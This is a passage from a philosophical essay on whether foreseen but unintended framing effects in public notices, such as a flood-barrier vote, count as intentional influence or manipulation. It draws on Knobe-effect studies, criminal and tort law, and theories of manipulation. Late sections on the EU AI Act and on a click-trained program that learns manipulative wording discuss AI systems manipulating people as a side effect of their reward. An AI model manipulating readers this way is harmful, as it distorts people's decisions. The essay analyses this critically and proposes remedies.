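A second experiment, with 42 people, moved the story to a battlefield. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill because he wants to capture it, and he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order sent them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30% said he did so intentionally. Across both experiments, blame for the harm averaged 4.8 out of 6, while praise for the help averaged only 1.4. People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the effect intentional. This fits Duff's view that to call an action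 intentional is to hold someone responsible for it.

The editor in the flood town is a lot like the chairman. She knows frame A will raise support for the barrier, but she doesn't care about that; she wants a short notice. If people judge her as they judge him, they will say she swayed the vote intentionally if they think the swing was bad, but not if they think it was good. The town is divided over whether to keep the barrier, so two neighbours could agree about everything that went through the editor's mind and still disagree about whether she influenced the vote intentionally, because one of them wants the barrier gone.

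### "Intentionally" without an intention

The word "intentionally" may also mislead us about what people think the chairman had in mind. In a 2004 follow-up, *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe gave the two stories to 63 more people. He asked some whether the chairman harmed or helped the environment intentionally, and others whether it was his *intention* to do so.

| Those who said yes | Harm | Help |
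|---|---|---|
| He did it "intentionally" | 87% | 20% |
| It was his "intention" | 29% | 0% |

Only about 16 people answered each question, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 87% and 29% is too large to attribute to chance. Most people seem to think the chairman harmed the environment intentionally without intending to harm it. Philosophers such as Bratman had argued on other grounds that this combination is possible, and Peet relies on the finding when discussing Ben and the gas.

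So ordinary judgement gives some support to the numbered argument's conclusion that the influence is "intentional", but little to the claim in step 4 that a person intends whatever they decide to do. By ordinary standards, we could often say that an indifferent informant "influenced them intentionally" when the effect was bad, but seldom that she "intended to influence them". Influencing people intentionally in this sense might make the editor a manipulator on Renzo's definition, though still not on Noggle's.

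The distinction between the two expressions isn't perfectly clear. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of research on blame, reports that people are also more willing to say that the harmful chairman *intended* the outcome, *knew* about it and *decided* to bring it about. The finding about *decided* matters for step 3, according to which anyone who knowingly picks a frame decides on its effect. The examples that make this step attractive mostly involve terrible effects, like Ben killing a family for money. If a bad effect makes people more willing to say that someone decided on it, those examples may make the step look stronger than it is for a harmless effect, or for a shift of a few points in a local vote.

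### Who shares this judgement

The original samples were small, but the result has held up well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two successful ones, one of which found a somewhat larger effect than the original. The best evidence comes from *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), which presented the chairman case to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Of those who read about harm, 90.5% said the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% of those who read about help.

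The asymmetry was stronger among managers and much weaker among first-generation immigrants. In the harm story, even the minority who said he had not acted intentionally gave him an average blame rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6. They evidently didn't think lacking an intention excused him.

Outside Europe and the United States, results are more mixed. Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017), in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, found the usual pattern in the United States, South Korea and one of two groups in Mexico. In Samoa it reversed, with more people calling the *good* side effect intentional, and results in Vanuatu leaned the same way. The story used in those two places had a high chief making the decision. When a commoner made it instead, far fewer people called the good side effect intentional (42% instead of 92% in Samoa).

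Rank affected people's judgements in the United States too. About 92% of one group of students said that a chief executive had harmed the environment intentionally, but only about half of another group said so of a co-worker. The groups were small, but if the result is right, people may be more likely to say that a government agency swayed them intentionally than that a neighbour did so using the same words.

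At least one study, Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, failed to replicate the asymmetry in any of its 16 new scenarios with 416 Iranian students. With 26 students per scenario and different stories, it doesn't outweigh the larger studies, but it is another reason not to treat the asymmetry as a fixed part of the concept of intentional action.

### Why harm sounds more intentional

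Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that the pattern reflects what the word "intentionally" implies in conversation, not what people think intentional action is. Saying "he didn't do it intentionally" usually sounds like an excuse, so people who want to blame the chairman may say he acted intentionally just to avoid excusing him.

Knobe tested this without using the word "intentionally". Willingness to say that someone did something "in order to" achieve a goal is indirect evidence that the speaker considers the action intentional. For example, it sounds wrong to say that someone tripped in order to get a beer, because people trip by accident. Knobe asked 77 people how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment "in order to increase profits". On a scale from −3 to +3, the harm sentence scored +0.6 and the help sentence −1.

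A later experiment by Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood seemed to restore support for the conversational explanation. Participants who could say that the chairman knowingly did harm and deserved blame for it tended to accept that he had not done it intentionally. But they had to accept or reject all of this as a single statement. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, asked 67 people to rank four statements, two of which blamed the chairman. The top choice for 52% was that he harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, and for 21% it was that he didn't do so intentionally but was to blame. If people said "intentionally" only to blame him, the second of these should have been more popular.

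Another idea is that anger at the harm distorts people's judgement. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports evidence against this, since emotion didn't account for the influence of moral considerations. But Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues (2025), in *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, found that people who reported a more reflective style of thinking, or who took longer to answer, called bad side effects less intentional. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning corrects a bias. The 172 participants were mostly students, and the study only measured how participants usually think, so the result doesn't show that making someone reflect would change their answer.

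The best explanation seems to be one Knobe later proposed with Dean Pettit, that we compare a person's attitude with the one they ought to have. We expect the chairman to be reluctant to harm the environment and pleased to help it, so his indifference looks rather favourable to the harm but lukewarm about the help. In *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?*, Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) compared four explanations, including blame and the unexpectedness of the effect. Differences in the expected attitude explained people's judgements best, and changing that expectation experimentally changed the judgements as predicted.

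The norm behind the expectation needn't be moral. In *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015) found the same asymmetry in four- and five-year-olds, and not only for moral rules.

If this explanation is right, whether influence seems intentional depends partly on how people think an informant *should* feel about it. Most of us probably expect a public agency to be reluctant to sway a vote, so an editor who is indifferent to the forecast effect will seem to have swayed it intentionally. A surgeon who dislikes the influence of the survival figure, and quotes it only because she has to say something, has the attitude we expect of her. People may therefore be less inclined to call her influence intentional, although she foresaw just as much as the editor.

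### Is it manipulation?

None of these experiments tested judgements about manipulation, and a person can call an influence intentional without calling it manipulative. No published experiments appear to test whether people call an influence manipulative when the influencer foresaw its effect but did not aim for it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), a proposed research agenda, calls for more work on the ordinary concept of manipulation in general.

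In the closest study, *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, 961 people from 46 countries described and rated an occasion when they suspected that someone had manipulated them outside their awareness. Everyone picked a case that already looked like manipulation, so we can't infer from their answers how they would judge someone who influenced them without aiming to manipulate them.

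The missing experiment would be easy to run. One group could read about the partisan and another about the editor. In some versions the frame would move voters towards careful thought, and in others away from it. If participants judged the editor manipulative only when the effect was bad, they would be using "manipulative" in the same way as "intentionally". If they never judged her manipulative, the excuse "I did not aim at it" would have more popular support than Knobe's results suggest.

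### Virtual certainty in English law

English judges have had to decide, mostly in murder trials, how far foreseeing a result can substitute for aiming at it. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury, and judges normally leave the jury to interpret "intention" using common sense. This is harder when the defendant was plainly trying to do something else.

In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the baby died of a fractured skull. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that it could infer intention if the father realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that this test was too broad and reduced his murder conviction to manslaughter. In such cases, a jury may find intention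 only if death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of the defendant's act and the defendant knew that it was.

The wording sets a minimum that must be met before jurors may find intention. It doesn't mean that people intend whatever they know to be virtually certain, which would come close to Bentham's oblique intention. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2003 that a jury may find intention from foresight of virtual certainty, but that such foresight doesn't define intention. In principle, a jury could be sure that a defendant foresaw a death and still decide that he didn't intend it.

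The rule covers people like Duff's plane bomber, who wants the insurance money and not the passengers' deaths. Without it, a jury might feel obliged to acquit him of murder. The rule lets jurors convict him without deciding how an end differs from a side effect he knew would follow. Judges have been more lenient where the defendant had a good reason to act. At the 1957 trial of the doctor John Bodkin Adams, the judge told the jury that a doctor may give proper treatment to relieve pain even if it incidentally shortens the patient's life.

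### Purpose, knowledge and substantial certainty

American criminal law often avoids the problem by using separate words for intended and foreseen results. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, distinguishes acting *purposely* from acting *knowingly*. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their conscious object, and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. The partisan swings the vote purposely, while the editor does so knowingly if the forecast is reliable enough to make the swing practically certain.

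For murder, either purpose or knowledge is enough under the Code, so prosecutors rarely need to prove which one the killer had. For soliciting a crime, which people mostly do by speaking, the Code requires a purpose of promoting or facilitating it. Someone who publishes true information while knowing that a reader will use it to break the law has not solicited a crime unless they published it for that purpose. The solicitation rule is a better guide to framing than the murder rule, and it favours the editor.

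By contrast, American tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another, treats a person as intending a harmful contact if they either want it or are substantially certain it will happen. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit on it, and she fell and broke her hip. The Supreme Court of Washington held that he could be liable for battery even if he had no wish to hurt her, as long as he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. This rule separates battery from carelessness, but it doesn't show what the boy was trying to do.

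Taken literally, the rule would make the owner of many factories an intentional wrongdoer, because the owner knows that some worker will get hurt. The American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts* therefore recommends limiting the rule to cases where the defendant is substantially certain of harming a particular person, or someone in a small group in one place. An informant who knows that "holds" will move 18 in every 100 voters, but not which ones, is in much the same position as the factory owner.

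### Why murder is an imperfect model for speech

The first difference is the degree of certainty. An informant with good forecasts may be virtually certain that A will win more support than B, but not that the barrier will survive under D, with its 52%. A surgeon can't be virtually certain of changing any one patient's mind. Many framing effects would therefore fail these tests even though the speaker foresaw them.

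The legal rules also start from a result that people have a duty not to cause. Once somebody has died, the jury has to decide how much blame the killer deserves, and it makes sense to treat near-certain knowledge almost as severely as purpose. No comparable duty forbids moving someone's opinion by means of true words. Showing that the editor knew the result would be 64% tells us that she must answer for it, but not that there was anything wrong with it. (The result also depends on thousands of voters making up their own minds, and courts are generally slower to hold someone responsible for what other people freely choose to do.)

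The most important difference is that Woollin could have put the baby down and the bomber could have stayed at home, but the editor has to publish something. If foreseeing a near-certain result were enough for intending it, she would intend a result whether she printed A or B. A rule that convicts the bomber because he could have refrained is much less useful when every option has a known effect. The doctor who relieves pain is a closer comparison, because in that case courts ask whether the treatment was proper.

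### Objective or effect in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of artificial intelligence, and it doesn't always require intention. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) discusses the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which covered techniques "with the objective to or the effect of materially distorting" behaviour. The final Act of 2024 still covers techniques with either the objective or the effect.

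To be banned, a system must also use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025, and breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

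Intention is unnecessary mainly because of the word "effect". A company can't escape the Act by showing that it aimed only at sales or clicks if the result was distorted behaviour. Under the Act's preamble, nobody need have intended the significant harm either. But the word "purposefully" makes intention necessary again, at least for manipulative techniques, because it describes the technique itself.

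How much it brings back depends on how one reads it. Franklin and colleagues use a definition of aiming at an outcome much like Ashton's, but they also require the system to gain from the outcome. A system that printed "holds" purely for brevity would therefore not be aiming at the extra support.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which are not binding, take a broader view. They ask whether a technique is designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively aims to do so. They also allow that the ban can cover a system that manipulates people without its provider or user intending this, for instance because it picked up manipulative techniques in training. That could include a program that learned from readers' clicks which wording pleased them. (Some philosophers also do without intention. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, for example, treats manipulators as negligent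 about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person.)

Subliminal techniques don't have to be purposeful to fall under the rule, so much depends on what counts as subliminal. The narrow definition covers only presenting something that people don't notice, so a printed notice doesn't qualify. Franklin and colleagues prefer a wider definition, which also covers cases where people are unlikely to realise how an influence works or how it affects their decision. Most framing effects would meet it. If a court accepted this definition, an AI system's choice between "holds" and "overtopped" could fall under this part of the rule whatever the system was aiming at.

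The remaining conditions would still exclude most framing. To show that a notice led people to a decision "they would not otherwise have taken", we have to say what they would have decided otherwise, which raises the old problem of finding a neutral wording. Suppose we use the reference belief as the baseline. If an AI system prints frame A to win votes, the town still makes the decision that careful thought would lead to, so it is hard to point to any significant harm. If another system prints frame B because that was the agency's house style, the town gives up a barrier that it would have kept, and people may lose their homes. The second system comes closer to meeting the Act's conditions on effect and harm, even though only the first has the objective of swaying voters.

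## When is intentional framing manipulation?

Even if the numbered argument succeeds, and the partisan with frame A, the scrupulous official with D and the clerk with C all influence the voters intentionally, it doesn't follow that any of them manipulates the voters. A teacher who explains fractions also influences a class intentionally, without manipulating it.

*Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) distinguishes two ways in which manipulation might require intention. The weaker requirement is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them. The stronger one is that a manipulator must intend something in particular, such as making someone violate a norm of good thinking. At best, the numbered argument shows that each speaker intends to produce a certain level of support. Whether that makes anyone a manipulator depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers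 disagree about.

### Trying to lead people astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. A belief should be true, and people should attend to it only if it is relevant to their situation. An emotion should fit the facts and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever further from its ideal setting.

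A true statement can still be manipulative. In one of Noggle's examples, two dinner guests are competing for the affection of a third. One of them tells the other, a chemist, about a new scientific finding, knowing that he will launch into a long monologue and annoy the person they both want to impress. The chemist may even be grateful for the news, but the speaker manipulated him because the speaker meant to distract him from what mattered that evening.

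Noggle uses the term "non-rational counselling" for trying to move a lever *towards* its ideal setting. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight, isn't manipulating the listener. The official seems to be a counsellor of this kind. Putting one sentence before another isn't an argument, but the official does it to bring voters closer to the view they would reach by thinking carefully.

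The clerk's intentions depend on what he knows. From the forecast, he knows that C will bring 58% support, but not that careful thought would bring 51%. If he has only the forecast, he intends the 58% support at most, and doesn't intend any error. If he knows both figures and has weighed them, steps 3 and 4 also apply to the 7-point gap, so he intends that too. The argument can therefore bring him close to Noggle's definition only if he knows something that a forecast of reactions doesn't contain. Even then, it seems strained to call following a house style an attempt to lead people astray.

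Whether the partisan is manipulating voters depends on what he believes. Noggle judges an influence by the ideals that the *influencer* accepts for the other person. His two main reasons are that lying works the same way, since a liar says what he himself disbelieves, and that people could otherwise manipulate others without being able to tell. So a partisan who thinks the facts justify 51% support, and prints "holds" to get more, is a manipulator. A partisan who prints the same words and wants the same result isn't one if he sincerely thinks that clear-headed voters would keep the barrier and that "overtopped" frightens them out of it.

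Noggle accepts consequences like this. He says that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't manipulating, because the racist thinks the fears are justified. The sincere racist may still be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist, since he holds the racist beliefs. Similarly, the sincere partisan may be biased or careless with evidence even if he isn't manipulative.

Jason Hanna uses an objective standard, so if the word "holds" makes voters deliberate worse, the sincere partisan manipulates them whatever he believes. Hanna's definition also strengthens the numbered argument, because the use of non-rational means has to be intentional but the harm to deliberation apparently doesn't. If the clerk intentionally uses an order effect and it makes voters deliberate worse, he may already meet the definition.

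Massimo Renzo's definition does not count the clerk as a manipulator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo's manipulator interferes with people's reasoning "in order to induce them to fall short", and the clerk has no such purpose. Renzo thinks people also fall short when they do the right thing for the wrong reason, such as voting for the barrier because "holds" sounds solid. The partisan may therefore have this purpose even though frame A leads the town to the decision that careful thought would support.

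All three definitions assume that we can tell when people are thinking badly. The encyclopedia notes that there are many notions of a reason, and it matters which one we use. A voter with two minutes to read the notice might sensibly take a hint from its tone, but it would be lazy for someone with a week to do the same. *Against extensionality* argues that some but not all framing effects are rational. To the extent that this one is, less of the 13-point gap between 64% and 51% comes from the partisan worsening people's thinking.

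### Mistakes and mechanisms

Noggle's later and broader theory, the "Mistake Account" (2025), defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads people into a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement. For example, pressure may work on a voter who has concluded that the barrier costs too much but can't bring herself to vote against it after picturing water in the kitchen.

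Frame A seems to fit this account. If 51% is the right standard, at least 13 in every 100 voters support the barrier under A but wouldn't after careful thought. The official's position is harder to defend than before, because a nearly correct total can include many individual mistakes. Suppose that of the 51 voters in 100 who would support the barrier after careful thought, 9 oppose it on reading D, while 10 of the other 49 support it. The total is 52%, only a point too high, but 19 people have taken a different position from the one they would take after careful thought. Manipulation happens to individual people, so an official who wants to avoid it has to care about those 19 as well as the total.

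The clerk's case is harder to judge. Frame C also leads some voters into mistakes, but none of his goals depend on those mistakes, and he would be just as happy if the order of the sentences made no difference. Voters would probably feel used if they found out about the partisan's table of forecasts, but might only feel annoyed to learn of the clerk's habit. A theory that says manipulation is wrong because mistakes are bad has trouble explaining that difference. The encyclopedia raises the similar worry that people often experience manipulation as a violation, which seems worse than being wrong about something.

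Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, suspects that no definition of manipulation will work. He describes an ordinary morning full of manipulation, in which someone sets an alarm clock ten minutes fast, watches news framed to serve unannounced agendas, and texts a colleague a slightly dramatic account of why they will be late. Cohen argues that defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason would cover too much, because it would include dressing smartly for a job interview, which nobody normally calls manipulative.

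He instead treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which applies more or less strongly depending on how closely a case resembles the clear ones. The central idea is the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. The table applies the features he lists to the three speakers, though several entries are debatable.

| Feature | Partisan (A) | Official (D) | Clerk (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to operate people like mechanisms | Yes | To some extent | No |
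| Works by getting into people's heads | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Exploits a psychological vulnerability | Yes | Yes, to limit the distortion | Not deliberately |
| Lacks transparency | Yes | Yes, unless explained | Somewhat |
| Has effects that people don't want | For many | For some | For some |
| Differs from what people expect | Yes | Somewhat | No |

The partisan comes closest to a clear case of manipulation. The official comes closer than the clerk, even though D leaves total support much nearer to 51% than C does. This is because picking words from a table of predicted reactions is rather like operating a mechanism, even when the purpose is good.

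This may not trouble the official much, because Cohen doesn't think manipulation is typically bad. He argues that a good deal of it smooths over awkwardness and misunderstanding, and that people could hardly get along without it. If he is right, voters can't tell whether they have grounds for complaint just from knowing that the official was somewhat manipulative.

### When carelessness is enough

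Sunstein points out in *Manipulation* that a person who sincerely says climate change isn't real might be reckless or negligent but isn't lying. Noggle models manipulation on lying, so for him carelessness isn't enough for manipulation either, though other philosophers have weaker requirements.

Marcia Baron thinks that someone can manipulate through "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about how. Her account covers the more sophisticated partisan, who knows that the word "holds" wins votes but has never asked whether it does so through bad reasoning, and so falls outside Noggle's definition.

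Baron still requires some intention. Jongepier and Klenk report her example of a strange apology, in which someone is sorry for manipulating a friend but says they didn't mean to and didn't realise they were doing it. By contrast, the editor who printed frame A because it was short could sensibly say, "I'm sorry the notice misled you, I was only trying to be brief," and she would be apologising for carelessness. She never aimed to get anyone to vote for the barrier, so Baron's combination doesn't make her a manipulator.

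However, Baron adds that manipulators needn't be aware of their intention. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who give her less attention than she thinks they should. Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

An editor who hopes the barrier survives and sincerely finds "holds" the clearer word might be like Joan. Stricter theorists can reply that neither manipulates anybody. But if Manne is right, a speaker can't always tell whether she is manipulating someone, which undermines one of Noggle's reasons for judging speakers by their own standards.

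Michael Klenk goes further in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. He compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech made without regard for its truth. Klenk's manipulator influences people without regard for whether the method helps them recognise and respond to reasons. To avoid manipulation, an influencer must choose a method that helps people in this way, and must be disposed to choose a different method if it did not.

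One of Klenk's examples is a politician who wins over voters with good arguments for protecting the environment, which she doesn't care about. Her arguments give voters good reasons, but she would have used anything that worked, so Klenk counts her as a manipulator. Many people would probably call her insincere instead, so the test may be too broad.

The partisan fails Klenk's test because he would print a jingle about the barrier if it won more votes than any of the four frames. The official may fail it too. An official who cares only about getting close to 51% would also print the jingle if it brought support to exactly 51%, even though nobody could learn anything from it. Klenk says someone who cares about an influence's outcome but not its process seems manipulative. To pass his test, the official would have to reject the jingle and use the forecasts only to learn which notice best helps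 people think. So an aim that looks innocent on Noggle's 1996 account can be manipulative on Klenk's, depending on what the official would do to achieve it.

The clerk prints both sentences, which do give readers a reason, namely how often the barrier fails. If he would keep the usual order even after learning that it confused readers, he is careless about whether it helps them. But he has no wish about how they vote, whereas the encyclopedia describes Klenk's manipulators as neglecting whether people have reasons to do what the manipulator *wishes*. It might be better to call the clerk a poor informant than a manipulator.

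If accounts like these are right, "I did not aim at it" is a weaker excuse than it seems. The surgeon who has never heard of framing effects neither foresees nor intends one. She wants her patients to consent, and she quotes the survival rate because conversations seem to go better that way. If she has never asked herself whether this helps patients see their reasons for or against surgery, Klenk would still find fault with her, partly because she never tried to find out. On this view, she is careless even without foreseeing the effect, though foreseeing it would make her carelessness harder to excuse.

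Computer programs raise the same issue more sharply. A program like the town's, which learned from readers' clicks to print "holds", can end up using methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses. We could say that such a program manipulates because manipulation doesn't require intention, or that it doesn't manipulate because it has no intentions. Some philosophers prefer to say that it manipulates in a looser sense.

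Another option is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This seems right in the case of the flood town. A program that learns only from clicks isn't rewarded for helping readers understand anything, and whoever chose clicks as the reward could have noticed that. A simple improvement would have been to reward the program when readers could state the failure rate correctly.

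### Whose careful thought?

Even an official who passes Klenk's test has decided where the voters' thinking should end up. Renzo makes a related complaint about manipulating people for their own good. He says that someone who manipulates you into achieving a goal you already have is "still imposing my end on you" (the "my" is the manipulator's). The official may not meet Renzo's definition of manipulation, but voters could make the same complaint, since nobody asked them whether they wanted to be at 51%.

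The problem is worst where values are in dispute. An informant who wants voters to know the fact that water overtops the barrier in 5 years out of 100 imposes very little on them. But people can dispute how worried voters should be about it. Noggle concedes that we have no well-established criteria for deciding which emotion a situation calls for, and that reasonable people disagree about whether to feel hope or worry. He also admits that nobody has a procedure for deciding which facts are relevant.

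Voters who think carefully about a failure rate can reach different conclusions depending on what they consider. If they spent an evening imagining a flood in their own homes, perhaps 58% would support the barrier. If they spent it working out what else the town could buy with the money, perhaps 45% would. An official who used the first figure as the standard would print frame C, and the barrier would win the vote. An official who used the second would print frame B, and it would lose. Even an official who scrupulously matches the frame to the standard can therefore decide the vote by choosing which standard to use.

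The official may also have a stake in the result. Suppose the agency built the barrier, and the official honestly estimates that 60% would support it after careful thought. The closest frame is then C, at 58%. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the official is not manipulating voters by choosing it, just as the sincere partisan was not. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits that definition with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality. It does, but voters must then rely on an estimate they have never seen, made by someone who would like it to be high.

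The best reply is that the standard can be public. The agency could choose 200 residents by lot, let them spend a weekend questioning engineers and the town's accountants, and then count how many support the barrier. It could publish the method before anyone drafts a notice. A resident who thinks the accountants got too little time can then object, and the agency can repeat the exercise. The agency can also promise to use the frame closest to the result, whichever side that helps, and outsiders can check that it keeps this promise by showing mirrored forecasts to the official. If the agency has a stake in the outcome, someone else should run the weekend.

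The standard would be rough. If 102 of the 200 residents supported the barrier, the estimate would be 51%, but with ordinary sampling error the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 44% to 58%. That range includes the forecasts for B, D and C, so the weekend's result would count clearly only against A. Narrowing the range to 3 points either way would take more than 1,000 residents, which is a lot of people to bring together.

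A public method doesn't get rid of judgement either. Somebody has to decide whether a weekend is long enough and choose the experts. The official could answer that the clerk and the editor also apply standards to the voters without explaining them. That's true, but it repeats the mistake in the inevitability argument, because the need for some standard doesn't justify the official's. A public standard has the advantage that voters can see it and argue with it, and that it wasn't chosen to help one side.

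### Letting people trace a frame back

Another approach focuses less on what readers conclude than on whether they can work back from a framing to the facts. *Backtracking and the Ethics of Framing* (McKaughan and Elliott, 2013) proposes this for scientists who talk to the public, using research on the hormones vasopressin and oxytocin in voles and humans as its case study. It explains that scientists are supposed to stick to the facts so that their audience can make up its own mind, but some people also expect them to frame their work in ways that serve the public good, and these two demands often conflict.

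Under this proposal, experts may use a helpful frame as long as their audience can "backtrack" from it to relatively uncontroversial facts and see how the frame relates to their own values. McKaughan and Elliott recommend pointing out a frame's weaknesses, preventing misunderstandings, separating well-supported findings from speculation, and acknowledging the main alternative frames. They mention in a note that Elliott had defended the idea earlier. He argued that scientists have a duty to promote the self-determination of the people they inform, and that this requires making backtracking possible as far as is feasible.

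For the flood barrier, the agency might write, "The barrier holds in 95 years of 100, which means that water overtops it in the other 5. The first description tends to make people feel safer. The figure comes from past records, and we are less sure about the next fifty years." Frames C and D also give both descriptions, but here readers also learn that the two describe the same fact, how each tends to affect them, and how far to trust the number.

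This answers the complaint about imposed judgement better than a more accurate estimate of what people would conclude after careful thought. The official only needs to know how to let people decide for themselves how worried they ought to be. It also fits Klenk's test, because the official chooses the method because it reveals reasons. And it gives some protection against a partisan. If he has to include the explanation, readers can correct the impression his opening sentence gives without knowing his motives.

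But readers who can backtrack don't always do so. Many will stop after the first sentence, and in the study by Holmes and colleagues, people who noticed a sentence's influence were still affected by it. An informant who predicts well will know roughly how many readers will reach the explanation. A partisan could therefore put the explanation where hardly anyone will read it, and later cite it as proof of his honesty.

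The facts behind a frame may also be more controversial than they look. Residents might accept the failure rate and still disagree about whether the notice should have mentioned the cost of the barrier, or the families who would have to move without it. They can't trace a frame back to a fact the agency left out. Acknowledging alternative frames helps only if the agency includes frames its critics would use.

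The agency could at least test whether backtracking works by showing each layout to a sample of readers and asking them to restate the failure rate as a success rate and to say what someone on the other side of the debate would emphasise. If 70% can do this with one layout and 30% with another, the official has a good reason to print the first, whatever its effect on the vote, whereas a partisan would want to see the voting forecast before deciding.
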